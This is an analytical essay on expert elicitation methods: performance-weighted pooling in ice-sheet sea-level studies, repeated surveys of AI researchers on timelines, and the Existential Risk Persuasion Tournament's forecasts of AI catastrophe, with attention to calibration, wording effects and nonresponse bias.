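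An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. If A has the calibration score of 0.10 from the worked example, B has 0.83, and their information scores are typical of all their seeds, the products are 0.12 and 0.34, so A gets 26% of the weight and B gets 74%. A third expert with a calibration score of 0.008 would get no weight under a cutoff of 0.01. The theory of scoring rules requires a cutoff to make the weight proper in the long run, but doesn't determine its level. Organisers can pick the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the seeds, or choose a conventional level, such as the 0.01 used in the 2019 study.

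The method can weight experts very unequally. In that study, the organisers removed two experts who had misread the definitions, which left 20. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. Eight passed the cutoff, and two of those together received 58% of the weight. The other 12, all active researchers in the field, had no direct influence on the published forecast.

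The choice of weights made a large difference. When the analysts treated the ice sheets as independent, equal weights for all 20 experts gave a median contribution of 81 cm by 2100 under 5 °C of warming. The best-scoring cutoff kept only two experts and gave a median of 51 cm. The equal-weight pool had a calibration score of 0.13 on the seeds, which was not a strong reason to reject it. It scored lower than the weighted pools partly because its ranges were about twice as wide.

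### The American and European workshops

The two 2018 workshops used identical questions and procedures, and the supplement reports their results separately. The figures below are medians in centimetres with 90% ranges. They measure the ice sheets' contribution to sea level beyond what they would add by melting at their 2000–2010 rate. Each panel has its own best-scoring cutoff.

| | American panel | European panel |
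|---|---|---|
| 2100, 2 °C | 21 (−5 to 75) | 11 (−10 to 60) |
| 2100, 5 °C | 48 (0 to 157) | 42 (−5 to 198) |
| 2200, 5 °C | 118 (−12 to 505) | 142 (−16 to 610) |
| 2300, 5 °C | 211 (−15 to 750) | 245 (−10 to 982) |

Bamber and colleagues call this good general agreement. That seems fair for 5 °C, where the gap between the medians is much smaller than either panel's range. For 2 °C, the American median is nearly double the European one, although the gap is only 10 cm.

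The comparison involves fewer people than it appears to. Only two Europeans had calibration scores above 0.01, so the European column probably reflects the views of one or two experts, and the American column those of about two. The Europeans and Americans had also read the same literature, and the same organisers had recruited and briefed both groups. A more demanding check took place in the 1990s, when the authorities in Brussels wanted estimates of the consequences of nuclear accidents and required two separate teams to recruit different experts and run the same protocol in parallel. Those results also converged strongly, but few projects have the resources to do everything twice.

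The second workshop, held near London, also revealed an ambiguity in the questionnaire, which had asked how much ice would flow into the sea. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, and the part that already displaces seawater adds nothing to sea level when it floats away. The organisers went back to all 22 experts and found that four had counted the total discharge, while the rest had counted only the part that raises sea level. One of the four was heavily weighted, so the organisers used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures. Comparing the two panels' medians would not have exposed the problem, because most people on both panels had read the question as intended.

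### What changed between 2012 and 2018

These are the two studies' main results for 2100, in centimetres. The first study's figures start from 2010 and the second's from 2000, and both include the melting already under way.

| Answers given in | Warming by 2100 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.5 °C, the experts' own forecast | 10 | 29 | 84 |
| 2018 | 2 °C | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 2018 | 5 °C | 7 | 51 | 178 |

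Bamber and colleagues warn that the studies aren't directly comparable. But 3.5 °C is halfway between the two later scenarios, so averaging their figures gives a rough comparison, with a median of about 38 cm and a 95% quantile of about 130 cm. By that estimate, the median rose by about a third and the 95% quantile by about half.

New evidence is one explanation. Between the studies, glaciologists published models in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and satellites recorded further ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica. The experts' reasons changed in a way that fits this. In 2018, 18 of the 22 attributed Greenland's recent losses largely or entirely to outside forcing, such as warming, rather than natural variation, a clear shift from the earlier study. On West Antarctica they were as divided as before, with seven on each side and eight undecided. If the panel had simply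 become more pessimistic, its views on both ice sheets would probably have shifted. Greenland had also gone from having the narrowest range of the three ice sheets to having an upper tail comparable to West Antarctica's. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) identifies Greenland's surface melt as a dominant uncertainty for this century.

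New panellists are another possible explanation. Bamber and Aspinall did not name their experts, so readers can't tell how many took part in both studies. The repeat survey of 2012 avoids this problem because the same people answered twice. Their results for the rate of sea-level rise in 2100 barely changed, with a correlation of 0.988 between the two rounds. But the upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. New panellists can't explain this rise, which is in the same direction as the change in the later study.

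The methods changed as well. The first panel estimated yearly rates, which the analysts turned into totals by assuming a steady increase, while the second estimated three physical processes over the whole period. The organisers of the first study assumed how the ice sheets would vary together, but in 2018 they asked the experts, which raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The choice of weights could have mattered more than any of these changes. In a follow-up to the first study, nine experts considered 3 °C of warming, and the median was 58 cm with equal weights but 31 cm with performance weights. That gap is bigger than the apparent change between 2012 and 2018.

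So new evidence probably explains some of the increase, especially at the upper end, but the published results don't show how much. The organisers could have found out by putting the 2018 questions to the 2012 panel. Some reanalysis is possible because *Supporting data and files for PNAS paper* (2019) contains the later panel's anonymous answers. Researchers have also since had AI models repeat the 2018 exercise.

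### Do the weights work on new questions?

If the organisers calculate performance weights from the seeds and then judge the pooled forecast on the same seeds, a good result is only weak evidence that the weights help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, looked at 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015. The weighted pool beat the equal-weight pool in 32 of them when judged on the same seeds used to set the weights.

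Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised the objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and tested the pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. A fair coin tossed 14 times would land heads at least 9 times about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same technique on larger samples and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies and no significant difference in 40.

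Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts have equal weight, so the pool gives heads 50%. If a toss that came up tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives only a 32% chance to the tails it has to predict. Likewise, it gives heads only 32% when a heads is left out. Over ten tosses, this penalty makes the pool look almost a hundred times worse than it is. The bias is real, though two exactly opposite experts are the extreme case.

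Researchers then began to hold back larger groups of seeds. Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every division of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds in their own 33 studies, which each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

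The performance-weighted pools beat the equal-weight pools on the combined score, which is calibration times information, but did worse on calibration alone. Averaged over the studies, the weighted pools' calibration score on new questions was about 75% of the equal-weight pools' score, but their information score was about double. Multiplying these two ratios gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage of 1.44 that Colson and Cooke found. Performance weights therefore make the forecast narrower but somewhat less reliable, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the forecast is for. A coastal planner who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise might prefer equal weights.

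Some evidence for performance weights doesn't depend on this trade-off. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, although those predictions came from repeatedly reusing the same 62 studies. But performance weights don't help everywhere. The ratio of their performance to that of equal weights ranged from more than 7 in a study of flight-crew errors to less than 0.5 in one on surgery. In the first ice-sheet study it was 0.88, so equal weights did better.

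Using 80% of ten seeds to set the weights leaves only two for the test, so the result for any single study is weak evidence and only the total of 26 should count for much. Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he has made the data public, and the opposing results come from smaller samples or from code whose output doesn't match the standard software. On balance, weights based on one set of seeds do seem to keep some skill on another, but none of these studies tests whether they keep it on the targets.

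### Seed questions for AI timelines

There are many quantities an organiser could use to test AI experts in this way, such as the best score on a named benchmark at the end of next year, the length of software task that a model completes reliably, or the price of a fixed level of performance. Experts can give quantiles for each, and the answers are known within months. Questions about the past are riskier, because experts filling in an online survey can look up the answers. At a workshop, organisers can at least watch for this.

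A harder problem is that the calibration score treats the seeds as independent, which AI milestones often aren't. If ten seeds were so closely linked that their answers always landed in the same bin, a perfectly calibrated expert would usually see all ten in one of the middle bins and score about 0.001. Otherwise all ten would land outside the expert's range, and the score would be practically zero. The expert would fall below a cutoff of 0.01 either way. Real benchmarks are less closely linked than this, but organisers should still spread their seeds over different subjects, such as investment, chip supply, adoption by firms and results outside software. They should also expect twenty AI seeds to provide less information than twenty independent ones.

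The seed questions are also far removed from the questions of interest. A measurement from 2010 doesn't test anyone's opinion on whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse in 2150, although somebody who understands the uncertainty in Iceland's glaciers probably has a start on Greenland's, since both obey the same physics. The problem is more serious for AI timelines. Suppose two researchers agree exactly about next year's benchmarks. One thinks a few more years of such progress will produce machines that can do every job, and gives a median of 2032. The other thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes people employable, and gives 2070. They will get the same score on every seed question about benchmarks, and therefore the same weight. Seed questions about adoption might separate them a little, if the second researcher expects firms to find the new models disappointing.

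Skill on near-term questions could still partly carry over to distant ones. Setting ranges that are too narrow looks like a habit, and an expert who does it for next year's prices will probably do it for dates decades away. A very poor score on near-term questions is therefore a fair reason to distrust the width of an expert's distant forecast. A good score is weaker evidence, since it may only show that the expert can extend a trend by twelve months, and it is little help in judging whether the median is in the right decade.

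Organisers could measure how well short-range accuracy carries over to longer ranges by asking the same people about one, three, five and ten years ahead and keeping the answers. If those who do best at one year also do best at five, that is some reason to trust their ten-year forecasts. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both near and distant questions about AI, so its results provide early evidence on this. Forecasts for 2050 can't be fully tested until then, but an organiser who starts now would have the five-year results in time to reweight the panel.

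## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led the work. Each round can act as a second panel for the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents. AI Impacts also asked when AI would manage dozens of narrower tasks, and we can now compare a few of those forecasts with events.

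### Five surveys in eight years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task.

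| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which the pooled chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 |

The organisers showed most questions to only some of the respondents, so each date is based on fewer people's answers than the table suggests. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. The December 2024 round reached more than 1,000 researchers, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

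The forecast changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anyone who had used the 2022 survey to check the 2016 one would have concluded that researchers' opinion was settled, shortly before it changed. Whatever the true date turns out to be, at least one of the 2060 and 2047 forecasts is wrong by at least six and a half years.

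The median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, with only a modest change in the average researcher's forecast. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a straight line between those points gives a chance of about 33% by 2047. The 2023 respondents put that chance at 50%, about 17 percentage points higher. Where a curve is nearly flat, a modest change in probability moves the median by many years. Forecasts for narrower tasks, most of which researchers expected much sooner, moved far less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of these tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

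The pooled curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, a shift of two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. The 10% date moved later partly because seven years had passed without HLMI.

### The same people three years later

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues measured how forecasts had changed since 2016, both across the field and among the same people. A fresh sample gave 2060, close to the 2058 given in 2016. People recontacted from the 2016 survey had originally given 2062 as a group, but in 2019 they gave 2076.

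The fresh sample forecast a wait of 41 years, almost the same as the 42 years forecast in 2016. The recontacted researchers' forecast rose from 46 years to 57, which made the predicted date 14 years later. Few people answered both times, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that the shift was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. But the group was also too small to show that its members' views had stayed the same, so the recontact study can't count as support for the stability seen in the fresh sample.

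The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked the fresh sample about machines that could do almost every task, which is easier than doing every task. Small differences like this can change forecasts a lot. Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues, who surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, got a median wait of 25 years for machines able to do 90% of human tasks and 50 years for 99%. With the stricter 2016 definition, the fresh sample would probably have given a date later than 2060, and the recontacted group's forecast also moved later.

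A two-year match is also not quite as precise as it looks, because analysts have reported the 2016 answers as 2057, 2058 or 2061, depending on how they summarised them.

Two large panels of researchers can give nearly identical median dates for HLMI even if nobody on either panel has a settled view. This would happen if each researcher picked a date at random from the same distribution when the survey arrived. A person's answer in 2016 then wouldn't help predict the same person's answer in 2019. Surveying a fresh sample can show that the overall distribution of answers hasn't changed, but to find out whether anyone holds a stable opinion, organisers have to compare each person's two answers.

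The median could also have stayed steady while the mix of respondents changed. Established researchers might have grown more doubtful while newcomers arrived with shorter timelines, with the two changes cancelling out. The 2019 figures are consistent with this but far too limited to establish it. In either case, the match between 2058 and 2060 is good evidence that repeating this kind of survey soon afterwards would give about the same number, but it shows little about how firmly respondents believe that number and nothing about whether it is right.

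### Random halves that differ by 17 years

In each round of the AI Impacts survey, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats, fixed probabilities or fixed years. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and within 34 years in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022.

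Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between two surveys. The 2023 median might differ from the 2022 median because of ChatGPT, the extra conferences or respondents' mood at the time. The randomly assigned halves answered in the same weeks and had been exposed to the same news, yet the gap between them is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023.

A second panel that received the same mixture of formats would not reveal this effect of wording. In the earlier notation for comparing two panels, the effect belongs to the shared error *S*, which cancels when we subtract one median from the other. If both panels received an equal mix of the two formats, both medians would be about 24 years. If one panel received only fixed probabilities and the other only fixed years, the medians would be about 17 and 34 years, and one panel would seem twice as optimistic as the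 other even though their opinions were the same.

The wording test measures the difference between two formats, so it can't show which is more accurate. The two halves of the 2023 sample gave dates of about 2040 and 2057, so at least one must be wrong by eight and a half years or more, whatever the true date turns out to be. Averaging the formats produces 2047.

This problem affects trends less than dates, provided that the organisers keep the mixture constant. The later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So researchers do seem to have brought their expectations forward in 2023, although the date itself remains uncertain.

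### Every task and every occupation

Another difference in wording produced a much larger gap. Some respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In every survey, the pooled forecasts put this date far later than the date for tasks. The date for occupations should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks.

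| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A contradiction can evidently be as repeatable as anything else. Three panels in seven years reproduced this one.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several. Respondents in the occupations group first considered four particular jobs and named one that machines would take over late, which may have brought obstacles to mind. The organisers also told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference can't explain much of the gap. The occupations curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so linear interpolation puts it at about 15% in 2047, when the tasks curve reached 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, researchers would have to put the chance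 of a major disruption to science before 2047 at 70% or more. Even if the occupations curve had reached 20% by then, they would have to put that chance at 60% or more.

Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one asked. Both versions told them to think about feasibility, not adoption, but "automation of labor" suggests factories and redundancies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the wording expressly excluded. Survey respondents, with less time to check the wording, could have made the same mistake.

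The 2016 answers about single jobs suggest that the gap isn't explained by a few unusual occupations being automated last. Taken literally, the median answers imply that machines would be better than people at every task decades before they could do the respondents' own job, AI research. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 30 years for every task and 109 years for the job of an AI researcher. For those from North America, the medians were 74 and 124 years.

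### What the published curve leaves out

Analysts chart such answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and then combining the curves. Adamczewski stresses that both steps require judgment. These judgments can greatly change the parts of the chart that readers look at first.

Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 6% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve, the type used in these surveys, passes almost exactly through all three points and reaches 50% about 190 years ahead, but the respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years. The curve would be the same whether they think the chance levels off at 30% or that the milestone will certainly be reached within a century.

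The choice of formula matters little for the pooled HLMI date, which is 24 years after the survey and well inside the period that respondents considered. It matters more for the full automation of labor, which is dated 93 years after the survey. The half of respondents who were given the fixed-years format were usually asked about years no more than 50 ahead, so their curves around 2116 came largely from the formula.

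Combining the curves hides disagreement in a different way. In the 2016 survey, the pooled wait for HLMI was 45 years, but it was 30 years for Asian-educated respondents and 74 for North Americans. A reader who saw only the pooled figure might think the field's estimates clustered loosely around 2061, when two large groups were 44 years apart, one earlier than that date and the other later.

Charts of these results often include a shaded band that shows how precisely the analysts know the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of opinion. The band narrows roughly with the square root of the number of respondents, so a sample four times as large halves its width even if nobody changes their mind. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 band in their own chart is thinner than the 2022 band because more researchers took part, not because their views had converged. AI Impacts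 has published the anonymised 2023 answers in full, so readers can check the actual spread.

### Different conferences, different countries

Most respondents came through a few large machine-learning conferences, so other informed people might have answered differently. Checking whether they would have is a test of disagreement coverage, and the evidence is mixed.

Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked other specialists an almost identical question. Walsh's median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the Grace survey. When the AI Impacts team expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, the change in population also had no notable effect on opinion.

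Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner, and with more certainty, than people at two general meetings, ICML and IJCAI. The choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast in the survey. People who think human-level AI is very far off are unlikely to attend a conference about it, so the difference probably reflects who attends as much as what they know. An organiser who recruited a second panel there could mistake its members' enthusiasm for inside knowledge.

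In 2016, forecasts varied more with where respondents had studied than with which of these specialisms they belonged to. The median forecast for HLMI was 28 years away among people who had been undergraduates in China and 76 among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, although many of the Asian respondents were working or studying elsewhere when surveyed. In 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. Two panels could therefore disagree by several years only because one included more researchers educated in Asia.

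Researchers in different regions agreed much more closely about the near future. The 2016 medians for Asia, Europe and North America were between 10 and 13 years for truck driving, but ranged from 104 to 169 years for the full automation of labor. An organiser could not have used seed questions about trucks to detect the disagreement about full automation.

In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected HLMI. If long experience or influence in the field drew people toward a particular answer, we would expect to see some correlation. Inviting more eminent people probably wouldn't change the result much.

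### Researchers who did not reply

About four in five of the people invited in 2016 did not take part, and the proportion was higher in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* puts the number of invitations that year at about 20,000. This is a concern because people with strong views about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

The organisers took some sensible precautions in 2016. They kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered people money and left the subject out of the invitation. They also looked up 399 researchers who had not responded and found them much like the respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. In 2023, most groups also replied at similar rates.

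These checks are weaker than they look. Seniority and citations had no clear relation to people's timelines, so a match on them is almost no evidence about whether the researchers who didn't respond had different timelines. The match on country is more useful, since region did predict the answers. But no such comparison can detect a difference of opinion between two researchers with the same background when one is interested enough in the subject to respond and the other is not.

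A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that answers to its questions about danger probably overstate concern, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the survey. Keeping the subject out of the invitation should help, but it can't stop people from opening the survey, looking at the questions and leaving. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective.

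The same reasoning suggests that the published timelines are shorter than those of the field as a whole, since a researcher who expects nothing dramatic for a century has less reason to spend time on the subject. The effect could be large. If 15% of researchers reply and give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the other 85% would have said 30%, the field's true average is 33%. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because only 21% of the 2016 respondents worked in industry, and the people building the largest models may have had shorter timelines and less spare time. The first bias seems more likely to be the larger one, but nobody has measured either.

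If a second panel is recruited with the same invitation, the same kinds of people will fail to respond, so comparing the two panels can't reveal the bias this causes. The people recontacted in 2019 who took part had responded to two invitations. In 2016 their forecast had been 2062, close to the full sample's 2058, so they had at least started out with typical views.

### Milestones that have come due

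Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but AI systems can already do some of the narrower tasks. The organisers called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year, whether or not any of them would choose to. A demonstration therefore shows that a task was feasible by then, but the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory tried. This makes it much easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, so a list of early arrivals will tend to overstate the forecasters' bias towards late dates.

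Some errors are too large for this to explain. The 2016 panel expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones at the end of 2022. The largest error so far is in mathematics. In 2023, about 250 researchers considered each of 39 tasks, and the two they expected to take longest were both mathematical. They gave 2045 for proving theorems that a top journal would publish, and 2050 for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house five years before proving publishable theorems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median for solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

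In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. This was 21 months after the survey and in the same month that AI Impacts published it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, on 20 November. AI has also reached the less ambitious milestone, solving dozens of other open problems, sometimes under human direction. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. The winners were protesting against the AI companies' conduct, so they had no reason to exaggerate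 the models' abilities.

The 2023 and 2024 panels provide a real example of shared error. Their dates for a major mathematical problem were four years apart, which is good agreement for a forecast of this length, but they were 24 and 28 years too late. Surveying another thousand researchers would have made the median more precise but no more accurate. If the researchers who ignored the survey really did have longer timelines, the field as a whole was even further off than the respondents.

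The forecasts spread probability over many years, so a median alone doesn't show how unlikely an early solution was thought to be. The 2023 forecast for HLMI gave a 10% chance within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24. If the 2024 forecast for mathematics had the same shape, it gave roughly a 3% or 4% chance of a solution within two years. Events that unlikely do happen, and the other mathematical milestone adds little evidence because the same advance brought both within reach. The outcome is therefore strong evidence against the panel's judgment of mathematics, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the researchers are in general.

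It also gives no simple correction for HLMI. Computers can check proofs, so it is unusually easy to train AI on mathematics and mark its answers, which is not true of rewiring a house. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they master, and an early success on another task does not change it.

The researchers had put mathematics last, which is a problem for their forecasts. When asked in 2023 to name one of the last occupations to become automatable, they chose computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. They expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem three years later than they expected machines that could do everything. Proving publishable theorems, which AI has also done, was second to last on their list. Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper was third to last, and they expected it in 2042.

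## Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The surveys of AI researchers took each respondent a few minutes, and nobody had to defend an answer.

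The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts about elections, prices and protests, mostly no more than two years ahead. The specialists knew the subjects but had no comparable record. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explains its purpose in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says the figures for existential risk that people usually quoted at the time came from a book by one philosopher, Toby Ord, and the organisers wanted to know whether a large group of informed people would give similar ones.

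### Four stages and several kinds of reward

In the first stage, participants forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and specialists into separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. In the third stage they merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' conclusions. The organisers asked for written reasons throughout and received more than five million words.

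The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered those about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

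The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the shorter-range questions, using a proper scoring rule. A small bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

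### An eightfold disagreement about extinction

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

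The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction by then is about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times as high, although both figures are tiny.

Specialists and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agreed because the record of past impacts makes the risk easier to estimate. Nuclear war has no such record, and the specialists' estimate of 0.5% was about seven times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile the world is.

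The two groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The AI experts' median date for an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The groups still disagreed about the consequences when the organisers asked them, after the tournament, to suppose that AGI arrived by 2070. The experts then put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

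### What four months of argument changed

For AI extinction by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' figure went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. It passes a conventional significance test only if the forecasts were independent, and the forecasters had been talking to one another for months.

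The experts moved toward the superforecasters, while the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original position. News during the summer and dropouts may explain some of this. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the first-stage median includes the experts who later dropped out, and the most worried experts were the most likely to do so, the experts' median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

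Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Somebody who sincerely expects the danger to come late would make the same forecasts, so this pattern doesn't show much about motives.

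Karger followed the discussions as they happened and remembers some in which an expert would cite Ord's figures, a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and neither would change their mind. In other discussions, someone pointed out a fact that another participant had forgotten, and that participant revised their forecast.

### What the remaining gap proves

The experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If there was a best probability to give, given what people knew in 2022, then, as with the survey dates, the two answers can't both have been close to it. At least one group was wrong by a factor of 2.8 (the square root of eight) or more.

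The gap between the two groups doesn't show which one was wrong, and both may have been. If the best answer was 10%, both groups were too low and the superforecasters were further off, whereas if it was one in a million, both were too high and the experts were further off. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since there is very little research on whether anyone can forecast such unlikely events.

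Two well-calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event if they have different information. Before the discussions began, each group could have explained the disagreement by saying it knew things the other didn't. Months of exchanging reasons should have made that explanation weaker, provided that people read what the other side wrote.

Waiting for the outcome won't help much to show which group forecast better, since both expect a safe century. A century without extinction would favour the superforecasters by 99.62 to 97, and one without a catastrophe would favour them by about 1.1 to 1.

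People who use these forecasts have to choose one group's or run their calculations with both. Clancy used both when estimating whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts were used. Karger advises being less confident in the conclusion in such cases, which seems right, though unwelcome to someone who has to make a decision.

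### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 in all, apparently because it treats the parts of a question separately.

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures. Three were the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

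| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, the percentage is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster should see a result in the top fifth of their distribution one time in five. For the superforecasters, all three benchmark results fell in the top fifth or just outside it. If the benchmarks were independent, this would happen to a calibrated forecaster less than one time in a hundred. But better language models raise all three scores together, and if the scores were perfectly correlated, it would happen about one time in five. The experts' benchmark percentages are also low, but chance could explain them.

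The Olympiad result was a bigger surprise to both groups. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so it favours the experts' forecast by nearly four to one.

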